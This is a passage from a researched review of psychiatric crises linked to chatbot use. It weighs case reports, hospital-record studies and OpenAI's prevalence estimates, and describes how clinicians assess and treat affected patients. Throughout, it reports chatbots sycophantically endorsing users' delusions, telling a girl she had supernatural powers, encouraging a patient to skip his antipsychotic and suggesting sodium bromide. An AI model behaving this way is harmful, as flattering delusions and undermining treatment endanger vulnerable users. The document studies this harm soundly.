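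This patient's heavy ChatGPT use seems to have begun about a month before his family noticed any change in him, so it is harder to dismiss as a symptom of mania than the other two patients' use. Lost sleep is also a less likely trigger, because his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. He is sure that he would never have become ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists fully agree.

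The case report overstates the evidence for the chatbot's role in the man's illness. A first episode of mania often comes in early adulthood, sometimes after a period of stress, and many patients have no affected relative. Uploading 200 pages of diary might have been an early sign of the episode. One of the psychiatrists who wrote up the case had been warning of chatbot-related delusions since 2023, and may have been readier than others to see the chatbot as the cause. The chatbot probably contributed more to this man's illness than to the other two patients', but he might have become ill that spring anyway.

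Seven months is also too short to rule out bipolar disorder. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her mania cleared within three weeks of treatment. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. Despite her family history of mood disorders, the chatbot would have seemed a much more important factor if her doctors had stopped following her after a month.

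### Transcripts, timing and recovery

Mania is common in these cases. The British man, the Danish man and the girl were all manic, and Pierre and colleagues think the American woman may have been. Mania alone could explain long nights with a chatbot. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list four kinds of illness that cannot be reliably told apart using existing reports. One is a mood disorder in which the delusions happen to concern AI. The cases may therefore be a poor guide to how chatbots affect people with schizophrenia.

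Psychiatrists read the chat logs of all three adults, which makes these reports much more informative than a report without a log. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, describe a 41-year-old man who believed that unseen forces were targeting him because of his work with AI. He used cannabis and anabolic steroids and had previously had a drug-induced psychosis. Caldwell and Ho think AI probably made his symptoms worse, but they quote no conversations and rely largely on his father's report that he was working long hours with AI and hardly sleeping. He left the emergency department the next day, and they do not report what happened afterwards.

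A log can also change a diagnosis. The Danish man mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but the staff did not ask more about it. About six months after going home, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the log only after that. The log made his grandiosity much clearer, and the psychiatrist settled on a manic episode after considering another psychotic disorder. Even with a full transcript, Shah and Morrin could not see their patient's other chats, where he might have asked ChatGPT to be supportive.

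None of the reports shows that symptoms eased because the patient stopped using a chatbot. *The Methodological Quality of Case Series Published Early vs. Late* describes a standard checklist for judging case reports that includes "challenge/rechallenge". In drug safety, this means checking whether a problem goes away when the patient stops the drug and returns when they restart it. The British man stopped using ChatGPT at about the time he started olanzapine, caught up on sleep and stopped taking other drugs. The American woman's relapse looks like a rechallenge, but her psychiatrist had changed three of her medicines, and she was short of sleep again.

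The Danish man seemed to improve in hospital while still using ChatGPT. He later said he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out, so his apparent improvement does not count against the chatbot as a cause. His psychiatrists do not report when he stopped using it.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose chatbot encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. He improved over about three months, but during that time he both cut down on the chatbot and switched from tablets to injections of the drug, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped. The case is better evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment than that it can cause psychosis, because his delusions began before his heavy chatbot use.

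### Keith Sakata's twelve patients

In August 2025 Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, posted on X that he had seen a dozen people in hospital after "losing touch with reality because of AI". Harrison Dupré reported in *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis* that Sakata named lost sleep, drugs and mood episodes as other factors in the same thread. Later that month Sakata said in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they're probably making it worse* that AI "isn't causing psychosis" but speeds it up and makes it more severe. The second statement is more careful and fits better with his description of the patients, many of whom had a mental illness, used drugs, or had a physical risk factor such as pregnancy or an infection. The dozen patients were a fairly small fraction of the people he treats.

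Sakata's account is a clinician's observation, not a study. In the posts and the interview, he does not provide individual histories or chat logs, or say how he decided which patients to count. Pierre works at the same university and has seen a handful of cases, so the two may have some patients in common. Still, Sakata sees many people with psychosis and is well placed to notice changes among them.

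### What a case report can establish

Nissen and Wynn (2014) write in *The clinical case report* that the main strength of published case reports is that they can reveal something new. Their best-known example is thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed to pregnant women. In 1961 a letter in *The Lancet* warned of malformed babies, and a series of case reports followed. The chatbot reports have likewise established a pattern. Chatbots have endorsed, sometimes for weeks, the delusions of patients whom psychiatrists examined, and the chat logs help to show the order of events.

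Case reports are weak evidence that chatbots cause psychiatric crises. Nissen and Wynn argue that nobody can infer a cause from an uncontrolled observation, because two events can coincide by chance. Some cases are more convincing because the mechanism is known. Pierre and colleagues cite a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion, and doctors have long known that bromide can cause psychosis. No comparably well-understood mechanism links flattering replies to mania. Case reports linking thalidomide to malformations were also persuasive because those malformations were otherwise very rare. Psychosis and mania are common enough, and chatbots popular enough, that many people would become ill while using one even if chatbots were harmless.

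Case reports cannot show how often chatbot conversations are implicated in psychiatric crises, because they describe people who became ill and leave out those who used a chatbot and stayed well. To estimate a rate, researchers have to search the records of a defined group of patients, as *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* does at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

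The published cases do not fairly represent even patients who use chatbots. Medical journals tend to favour striking results, and Nissen and Wynn cite an analysis of *The Lancet* in which only 5 percent of case reports described a treatment that failed. A psychiatrist has more reason to write up a patient with a startling transcript than a manic patient whose chatbot advised him to sleep. But doctors also miss cases when they do not ask about chatbots, and the Danish man's case would have gone unreported if he had not read the newspaper.

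## How common these crises are and whether chatbots cause them

Nobody knows how many people have had a psychiatric crisis linked to a chatbot. Researchers have searched hospital records, OpenAI has scanned its users' messages, and reporters have asked clinicians what they see. These counts measure different things, and all of them may include people who would have become ill anyway.

### The Vanderbilt records

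The larger of two hospital studies comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI. Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues published it in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News, it covers 215,712 patients who received mental health care between 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, and 15 April 2026.

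The researchers searched these patients' notes for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". They discarded records unrelated to AI or without psychosis in the primary diagnosis, according to the abstract of an earlier version, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. That left 73 patients. Three raters read the notes and judged that 28 had AI psychosis, meaning chatbot use appeared to bring on or worsen their symptoms. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The other 17 had used chatbots for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

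The 28 cases of AI psychosis amount to about one in 7,700 patients. The share would be higher if only patients with psychosis were counted, because the total also includes people who came for depression, anxiety and other mental health problems.

Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61 percent) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with eight of the 28 who had AI-themed delusions but no recorded chatbot use (29 percent). The Russian science site N+1 gives further figures in an article by Лищук (2026), *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*. Three of the 17 neutral users were in a first episode. The patients with AI psychosis were also younger and more often had a diagnosis of "unspecified" psychosis, but both are typical of a first episode, so these differences add little information. The groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric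 admissions, prescriptions or suicide attempts.

The difference in first episodes may partly reflect what doctors ask. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, doctors look hard for a cause and are more likely to learn that the patient had been staying up late using ChatGPT. If a man who has had schizophrenia for twenty years says that an AI controls his thoughts, they may never ask whether he uses a chatbot. He would then be counted in the comparison group even if he used one every day.

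The raters also classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases (64 percent), the object of the delusion in six (21 percent), a catalyst in three (11 percent) and a co-author in one (4 percent). Only ten patients were outside the amplifier group, so at least seven of the 17 first-episode patients were in it. In the raters' judgement, these patients already had symptoms, which the chatbot made worse. That judgement depends on knowing when the first symptom appeared, which is often vague in doctors' notes, and nobody has clinically validated the rating system.

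The true number of patients whose psychosis involved a chatbot is probably higher than 28. The search found a case only if the patient or a relative mentioned the chatbot and a clinician recorded it using one of the search terms. A note that a patient "talks to her computer all night" would not match. But the raters may have blamed a chatbot for symptoms that would have worsened anyway, so the number of people harmed could be lower than 28.

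### Whether the timing implicates GPT-4o

Twenty-four of the 28 patients with AI psychosis came to Vanderbilt after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers point out that this coincided with the model's documented sycophancy. But ChatGPT's weekly users also grew from 100 million in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to the technology news site Tech.eu.

A rough calculation suggests that growth in use alone could explain why most of the cases came after GPT-4o's release. Suppose ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users until the release, then grew steadily to 800 million by October 2025 and stayed there. Suppose also that a week of use carried the same small risk throughout. About 88 percent of all use during the study would then have come after the release, so we would expect about 25 of the 28 cases to have come after it, close to the actual 24.

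The timing therefore does not implicate GPT-4o in particular. The usage figures are worldwide, and use in Tennessee may have grown more slowly, but clinicians were also becoming more likely to ask about chatbots. The better evidence against GPT-4o is that it endorsed delusions far more often than newer models did in tests. A sample of 28 patients is too small to show whether cases per user fell after August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

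### The Danish records

Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes how Østergaard's group in Denmark searched the records of the psychiatric services for a region of about 1.4 million people. The records contained more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The group searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, which they had asked ChatGPT to suggest. The search found 181 notes on 126 patients, which two researchers read independently before discussing any disagreements.

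One study found 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. Delusions worsened in 11 of these patients. Six had worsening suicidal thoughts or had asked a chatbot about ways to injure themselves, and five with eating disorders had used one to fixate on calories. A few others had worsening mania or used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

The same notes describe 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. Doctors have less reason to record help than harm, so these counts don't show that chatbots harm about as many patients as they help.

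Harmful cases appeared more often in the notes over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He also calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", because doctors in these services do not routinely ask about chatbots. Many cases are probably missing, but the study cannot show how many. The researchers acknowledge that it also cannot show that a chatbot caused any of the 38 patients to get worse.

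### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI can look for signs of illness in people who never see a doctor. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, among users active in a given week, 0.07 percent show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group.

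With 800 million weekly users, the psychosis and mania figure comes to about 560,000 people a week, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The figure for suicidal planning comes to 1.2 million. Multiplying these by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may show signs in many weeks.

OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also acknowledges that finding most of these rare conversations requires tolerating some false positives. If 2 in 10,000 users really showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a system that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 other users would flag nearly 7 in 10,000. That is almost exactly OpenAI's estimate, but about three-quarters of the flagged users would be false alarms. The accuracy figures in this example are invented because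 OpenAI does not publish the real ones.

Even a perfectly accurate estimate would not show how ChatGPT affected these people. It would include someone who has heard voices for ten years and mentions them while asking for a recipe, and it might include a suicidal person whom ChatGPT persuaded to phone a friend.

### The New York Times inquiry

In January 2026 Jennifer Valentino-DeVries and Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* published accounts from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. Many said chatbots had benefits, such as helping patients understand a diagnosis, according to a summary in *Psychiatrists Increasingly Navigating How To Treat Problems Caused By AI Chatbots*. They also described conversations that deepened patients' isolation or anxiety. More than 30 reported emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts.

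*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives two of the more specific accounts. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in the past year and thought chatbots had intensified the delusions of two. A psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of those seven may also be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt study, so adding the two numbers could count people twice.

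The inquiry shows that clinicians in many places have seen such patients, but it does not establish that a third of all clinicians have, because those with a worrying case had more reason to talk to a reporter. Other specialists, including Torous at his Harvard clinic, have had a different experience.

### Why the counts cannot be compared

| Source | Population | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
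| Vanderbilt records | 215,712 mental health patients over about 40 months | Psychosis that chatbot use appeared to bring on or worsen | 28 patients (0.013%) |
| Danish records | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients over almost three years | Any potentially harmful consequence of chatbot use | 38 patients (0.07%) |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users |
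| OpenAI | ChatGPT users active in a given week | Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of users |
| *The New York Times* | More than 100 clinicians | A dangerous emergency linked to a chatbot | More than 30 clinicians |

The Danish and OpenAI figures are both 0.07 percent by coincidence. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes from a period of almost three years describe harm from a chatbot, including harm to people with eating disorders. OpenAI's is the share of all ChatGPT users who show possible symptoms in one week, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them.

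The Danish rate is also more than five times the Vanderbilt rate, partly because the Danish researchers counted several kinds of harm, while Bergson and colleagues counted only psychosis. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions gives 0.02 percent, much closer to Vanderbilt's 0.013 percent. Both figures also depend on which patients each hospital treats and how often its doctors ask about chatbots.

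None of these studies compares how many chatbot users become ill with how many similar non-users do, though that comparison would be the most useful.

### How many cases to expect by chance

Some chatbot users would have become psychotic anyway, and the usual rate of first episodes gives a rough idea of how many. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found about 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 people a year. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If chatbots had no effect at all, and these users were like the people in the studies, one would expect:

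1,200,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 319,000 first episodes a year

An estimated 6,000 ChatGPT users become psychotic for the first time each week. Many of them would have long conversations with it as they became ill, and some of the transcripts would be alarming. A reporter could find hundreds of such people even if chatbots were harmless.

The meta-analysis's margin of error puts the estimate between about 264,000 and 380,000, but the uncertainty is greater than that because nearly four-fifths of the studies it reviewed were European. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in low and middle-income countries* reports rates for all psychotic disorders from 15.8 per 100,000 in São Paulo to 45.9 in Chengalpattu, India. Applied to 1.2 billion people, those rates would give 190,000 to 550,000 first episodes a year. ChatGPT's users may also be younger than the general adult population,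 which would probably raise the number.

This calculation assumes that chatbots have no effect, so it cannot show that they have none. If chatbots raised the risk of a first episode by 5 percent, they would cause about 16,000 extra cases a year. That increase would be too small to detect in the overall rate of psychosis, which researchers know only to within about 20 percent.

Statistics on first episodes could also miss most of the harm if chatbots mainly make existing illness worse. The raters at Vanderbilt thought chatbots amplified existing symptoms much more often than they caused new ones. The number of first episodes doesn't rise when a woman with schizophrenia relapses after a chatbot tells her that her neighbours are spies, or when a man who would have become manic in June does so in April.

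At the rate found by Jongsma and colleagues, the region covered by the Danish study would have had roughly 600 to 1,000 first episodes of psychosis during the study. The notes link chatbots to worsened delusions in only 11 patients, some of whom had probably been ill for years. The number is probably this low both because chatbots play a part in very few cases of psychosis and because doctors seldom record it when they do.

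### Other explanations for the link

Heavy chatbot use could be an early sign of psychosis, as Sarma suggests. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people starting to become psychotic are "hungry for answers". This explains well why they would be vulnerable to a chatbot, but also why they would use one heavily even if it did them no harm.

A third factor might also cause both the chatbot use and the illness. Someone who takes stimulants may stay up all night typing to a chatbot and also become psychotic from the drug. Lonely people may turn to companion chatbots, and isolated people may be more prone to psychosis for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

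Existing mental health problems could especially distort comparisons between heavy and light chatbot users. *Can We Predict Psychosis Outside the Clinical High-Risk State?* pooled four studies of people with early signs of a disorder other than psychosis, such as depression or bipolar disorder. These people developed psychotic disorders at a rate of about 12.9 per 1,000 a year, nearly 50 times the rate in the general population, though the estimate is imprecise. If 10 percent of heavy users and 5 percent of light users had such early signs, heavy users would develop psychotic disorders about 70 percent more often, even if chatbots had no effect.

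Researchers often deal with this problem by comparing people who are otherwise alike, such as heavy and light users who take no drugs. This works less well for sleep and isolation, because chatbots may affect both. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the less obvious harms of chatbot use, and suggests they may come before a crisis. If a chatbot keeps someone up all night and the lost sleep makes them manic, comparing only people who slept equally well would hide the harm. A study therefore has to establish whether the person stopped sleeping before or after the heavy use began.

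Reporting bias affects who appears in the evidence. Since the first news stories in 2025, relatives have been more likely to search a patient's phone for ChatGPT and to blame what they find. They may be right, but nobody searches the phones of people who stayed well. The Danish records suggest that doctors also miss cases. Reporting bias can therefore lead to both an undercount of cases and an overestimate of chatbots' role in the known ones.

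Current evidence cannot settle how common these crises are or whether chatbots cause them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, correctly concludes that reports of AI-associated psychosis cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen it. But people have to decide how to use chatbots before there is proof, and the tests in which chatbots endorsed delusions make it likely that they worsen some patients' delusions. The evidence that they cause new cases is much weaker.

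### Trials of chatbot use and wellbeing

Experiments on loneliness and mood are much more common than studies of psychosis. The best known, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), is a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI with 981 participants. The researchers randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

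People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The finding therefore does not establish that heavy use is harmful, although news stories often cite it as evidence of harm. The trial randomly assigned participants to voice or text, so it can show whether the two have different effects. The differences were fairly small and depended on how much people used the chatbot. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

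It also could not have detected an effect on psychosis. Following 981 people for four weeks gives about as much observation time as following 75 people for a year. At the usual rate, the chance that even one participant would have a first episode in that time is about 2 percent.

Research from 2026 has mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI for companionship predicts lower wellbeing, and that less contact with other people accounts for the link. This could be because chatbots displace friends, or because something else, such as the end of a marriage, leads people to see others less, feel worse and turn to a chatbot. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes earlier work in which users of companion chatbots said they felt validated and could rehearse social situations, but also showed increases in several kinds of distressed language.

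The evidence of short-term benefit is somewhat better because more of it comes from experiments. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Participants seemed to benefit because they felt heard. But in another experiment, texting a chatbot every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen person, though the two had met briefly beforehand. In a six-week study, college students given a wellness companion app reported better wellbeing than students who were not.

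*Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* says that studies suggest chatbots built for therapy help with common mental illnesses, but that there is little information about their quality and safety. Many of these programs use scripted replies, so a good result for one is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would affect a patient with delusions. Østergaard told Aarhus University that the trials so far had not impressed him and that chatbot therapy needs the same rigorous testing as other treatments.

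Chatbots could have these benefits and still cause rare but severe harm. If a chatbot improved most users' mood but caused psychosis in one in 10,000, a trial of a few hundred people would almost certainly find only the benefit. Trials also tend to exclude people with serious mental illness, who are probably the most at risk.

### Studies that could separate cause from coincidence

Researchers could follow a large group of people who are well at the start, record how they use chatbots, and see who becomes ill. Shah and Morrin call for population studies of this kind in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. But psychosis is rare. If heavy use doubled the risk, 100,000 light users would have only about 27 first episodes in a year, and 100,000 heavy users about 53. If researchers instead recruited people who already had early signs of another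 mental disorder, about 2,000 in each group would give similar numbers. They would still need to measure drug use and earlier symptoms carefully, because participants would choose for themselves how much to use a chatbot.

Chat logs can help researchers establish the order of events. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford University have planned a study that compares patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. If sleep data from patients' phones or watches were also available, researchers could see whether the all-night conversations began before or after the first odd belief. They could also compare each patient's chatbot use in the week before a crisis with their use a few months earlier. This would rule out differences between people, such as a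 family history of schizophrenia, as an explanation, but a patient might still have used the chatbot more because they were already becoming ill.

Changes to chatbots could provide a natural experiment. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, hundreds of millions of people switched models without choosing to. If GPT-4o had been making many people ill, psychiatric emergencies among ChatGPT users should have fallen soon afterwards. Detecting such a fall would have required hospitals to record chatbot use consistently before and after the change, and few did.

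OpenAI and its competitors could run a much stronger test. Companies often try a new model on a random fraction of users before releasing it to everyone. They could compare how often signs of psychosis or suicidal planning appear over the following weeks in users given a more sycophantic version and users given a less sycophantic one. Random assignment would roughly even out differences in sleep, drug use and isolation, and with millions of users even a small effect would show. The researchers would need to check a sample of conversations by hand, since a more agreeable chatbot might lead people to talk more openly about symptoms they already had. They would also have to stop the test early if one version looked dangerous.

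It would be unethical to assign patients to a chatbot that affirms their delusions, but researchers could randomly assign patients who already use one to pause, switch to a safer version, or continue as before. Because relapses are far more common in these patients than first episodes are in the general population, such a trial could show whether chatbots worsen existing psychosis long before any study could show whether they cause new cases. Østergaard has also suggested controlled experiments on how a chatbot's behaviour affects patients' symptoms.

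## How clinicians assess and treat patients whose crisis involved a chatbot

When a patient arrives at an emergency department convinced that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission, doctors cannot wait for research on such cases to be finished. They treat his illness much as they would have before chatbots existed, but they also have to find out what the chatbot told him, decide whether he should keep using it, and plan for his return home.

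### Questions about chatbot use

Patients often don't mention chatbots unless someone asks, and clinicians may not know what to ask. Torous's team described to more than 100 mental health clinicians a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had stopped going to a support group that helped him and was spending several hours a night talking to a chatbot. Most of the clinicians were curious about this, Torous reports in *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, but many did not explore how much he used the chatbot or in what pattern.

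Clinicians first ask which product the patient uses, because a companion chatbot may respond differently from a general assistant. Adrian Preda, a psychiatrist at the University of California, Irvine, recommends asking how many hours a day the patient uses it, how long the longest unbroken session was, and whether the patient ever uses it late at night. His advice appears in Psychiatric News' *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda*, a podcast in which AI-generated voices summarise his October 2025 report.

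Why a patient uses a chatbot can be more informative than how many hours they spend on it. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, suggest asking what the chatbot provides that other people do not, and what it is like for the patient when they cannot use it. Clinicians need to ask few further questions of someone who uses a chatbot to summarise lecture notes, but more of someone who has replaced their friends with one.

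Clinicians also ask what the chatbot said about the patient's diagnosis or medication. The British man who refused olanzapine had received advice on both. ChatGPT had also recommended supplements to him, so it makes sense to ask what patients have taken on a chatbot's advice. Hudon and colleagues add questions about whether the patient has discussed suicide with a chatbot or turned to one in a crisis. If the answer is yes, the clinician does an ordinary suicide risk assessment. Patients who answer no may still be at risk.

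Finally, Preda advises asking gently whether the patient feels they are talking to another being. A patient who says yes is not necessarily deluded, so the clinician needs to know how firmly they believe it. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, explains in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* that specialists rate unusual ideas from 0 to 6. Only a 6, which means complete conviction, counts as a delusion. Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire that asks whether patients believe a chatbot is conscious and whether they show signs also used to identify gambling disorder, such as hiding the habit or failing to stop. Sarma told UCSF Magazine that no single answer is necessarily a problem, but a combination may be.

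Hudon and colleagues present their questions as a guide for interviews, not a test, and nobody has validated the questions yet. They point out that writing only "uses ChatGPT" in a patient's notes does little to help the next doctor, and suggest recording the hours and purpose of use, along with any effect on beliefs, treatment or daily life.

The tone of the questions matters too. Shaddy Saba of New York University, who co-wrote a 2026 *JAMA Psychiatry* paper on asking patients about their AI use, compares these questions to asking about drug use without judgement, according to InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*. Patients may also talk more freely to someone other than a doctor. A peer-support worker learned that the 19-year-old who was skipping his antipsychotic spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called "Noah".

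### Transcripts as clinical evidence

Some patients admit to using a chatbot but do not reveal what they discussed. *The Parallel Consultation* calls the undisclosed content missing clinical evidence, and a transcript can supply it. The clinician can look for the first odd idea and check whether the user or the chatbot introduced it and whether it came before or after the first sleepless night. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest reading excerpts with the patient, who can explain what they meant and which replies they believed.

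The patient should normally decide whether to share the transcript. Torous asks whether the patient is willing to share it. Even if a relative knows the password, a patient who already believes that people are spying on him could take a secret search of his phone as proof. If a patient is too ill to decide, the transcript can often wait, unless someone is in immediate danger.

Hudon and colleagues warn that people enter trauma histories, medical documents and private details about relatives into chatbots. Insurers or lawyers may later read whatever a clinician copies into the medical record, so a few relevant excerpts are usually better than the whole log. Saving a copy of the log before changing the account is also worthwhile. The team treating the 19-year-old reasonably had him delete his chat history as part of a safety plan, but deletion could destroy the best record of how his illness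 developed.

### Finding the underlying illness

Doctors first look for physical causes, because some are dangerous and treatable. Confusion, fever, a seizure, or attention that comes and goes during the day suggests an illness affecting the brain, such as an infection. The British man was alert and not confused, and his blood tests were normal. Shah and Morrin report that his doctors did not order a brain scan, because he had no neurological signs and had recently taken several drugs.

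If the patient has used drugs, the doctor compares the dates of use with the start of the symptoms. Psychosis that begins soon after drug use and fades within about a month is probably drug-induced. If it lasts much longer, the patient probably has a separate illness. Prominent manic symptoms suggest bipolar disorder. Schizophrenia is more likely when delusions or hallucinations continue while manic symptoms are absent. American criteria for schizophrenia also require the illness to last at least six months.

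Shah and Morrin thought schizophrenia less likely in their patient because his mood symptoms were prominent and followed heavy drug use, and because he eventually recovered without an antipsychotic. They could not rule out bipolar disorder without years of follow-up.

A chatbot transcript cannot replace a diagnostic assessment. ChatGPT could call a man with a brain infection and a man with bipolar disorder prophets in similar transcripts, but the man with the infection needs urgent treatment for it. The diagnosis also affects long-term care, since a patient with bipolar disorder may need a mood stabiliser and an antidepressant could make him manic again.

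Preda partly disagrees. He proposes "AI-induced psychosis" as a possible separate syndrome, in which heavy chatbot use comes first and the patient becomes fixated on the chatbot. He contrasts this fixation with mania, in which thoughts jump between subjects. The British man does not fit this division neatly, because he was preoccupied with ChatGPT and his thoughts also jumped between subjects. Preda says his proposals need testing.

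### Treatment in hospital

Patients who are in immediate danger, endanger others or cannot care for themselves usually need to be admitted to hospital. Doctors detained the British man under a section of the Mental Health Act that allows compulsory assessment and treatment for up to 28 days. They gave him a sleeping drug and sedatives as well as olanzapine. He also had occupational therapy, music therapy and three sessions with a psychologist on managing impulsive thoughts. This was ordinary care for mania, except for the restriction on ChatGPT.

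Sleep is an early priority, and a hospital can help by taking away the patient's phone at night. Olisaeloka and colleagues also recommend cutting down on alcohol and drugs and rebuilding contact with other people.

For a patient who is suicidal but not psychotic, clinicians assess the immediate risk, treat any depression, and write a safety plan that lists warning signs and people to call. If a chatbot has been the patient's only confidant, the plan needs to include a person the patient can confide in instead.

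Shah and Morrin acknowledge that the "no ChatGPT" rule in hospital limited their patient's right to receive information under the European Convention on Human Rights. They considered it justified because he lacked capacity (the ability to weigh the relevant facts and decide for himself) and because the restriction was temporary and under review. It continued with his consent after he went home.

### Talking about the delusion

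Telling a patient that his belief is nonsense rarely helps. If he thinks people are suppressing his discovery, a doctor who dismisses it looks like one of them, and the chatbot seems to him the only one on his side. Agreeing with him is also harmful, because it repeats what the chatbot did and gives the belief a doctor's authority.

Clinicians usually take the patient's distress seriously without endorsing the patient's explanation for it. A doctor might say, "I can see how frightening this is, but I don't think your neighbours are watching you." Once the patient trusts the clinician, the clinician can ask what led to the belief and what else might explain it.

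The team treating the 19-year-old told him they were worried that advice from Noah, the chatbot, to stop his medication had put his health at risk, but they avoided debating whether Noah was right. They also met him for 45 minutes a week over four weeks to explain that chatbots tend to agree with users and are not conscious clinicians. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas report that he later said he was disappointed with the chatbot for misleading him. His antipsychotic injections may have done more than the explanations to change his mind.

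Explaining to patients how language models work may not be enough. The American woman who looked for her dead brother already understood this, and she became delusional anyway. Showing patients two models' replies to the same prompt might be more persuasive. The British man later made this comparison, and the difference made him think about safeguards. A clinician could try this with a patient, but if the second reply is also flattering, it could make the delusion worse.

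### Whether to ask a patient to stop

Preda recommends stopping exposure to the chatbot immediately, and says patients in case reports seem to regain their hold on reality relatively quickly afterwards. This is weak evidence that stopping helps, since other treatment usually starts at the same time. Girgis considers limiting or removing access to the chatbot the most important treatment. He wants clinicians to act before the patient is completely convinced of the delusion, because he thinks a person who has had full psychosis always remains vulnerable to relapse.

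Others are more cautious about restricting AI use. Morrin and colleagues make several recommendations for patients' digital safety but do not include avoiding AI, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). They expect AI to become part of everyday life, which would make a permanent ban hard to follow. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) suggests reducing use gradually, as with behavioural addictions, and notes that chatbots support many people. One psychiatric patient used ChatGPT between appointments for journaling prompts and to organise her priorities, according to an HMP Global Learning Network report from a 2026 conference.

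Banning chatbot use may also lead a patient to hide it, and then nobody will know if a chatbot tells him to stop taking his medication.

A short pause in chatbot use seems sensible during acute psychosis or mania. The patient loses little, and the pause may keep them from getting bad advice about their treatment when they are least able to judge it. Stopping suddenly is riskier for a lonely, depressed patient who confides only in a chatbot, and it would be better to find other support first. After the acute illness, limits that the patient helped choose are more likely to last than a ban.

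### Going home

In his safety plan, for example, the 19-year-old agreed to turn off the chatbot's memory, use it only for brief supervised tasks, and rely mainly on a peer group that met in person. The injections meant he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a tablet.

Missed medication may be the greater danger for patients who already have a psychotic illness. Girgis thinks the more common kind of AI psychosis, though the press covers it less, is a relapse after a chatbot persuades such a patient to stop treatment, but he offers no figures. A long-acting injection is reasonable if the patient agrees, but Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that no specific evidence yet supports it for patients whom a chatbot has discouraged from taking their medication.

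Relatives are often the first to notice a relapse. Clinicians can ask them to watch for longer chatbot sessions, withdrawal from friends, changes in mood, and trouble at work or school. The American woman's relapse followed lost sleep and changes to her medication, so a relapse plan that covered only her ChatGPT use would have missed much of the risk.

### Professional guidance and its evidence

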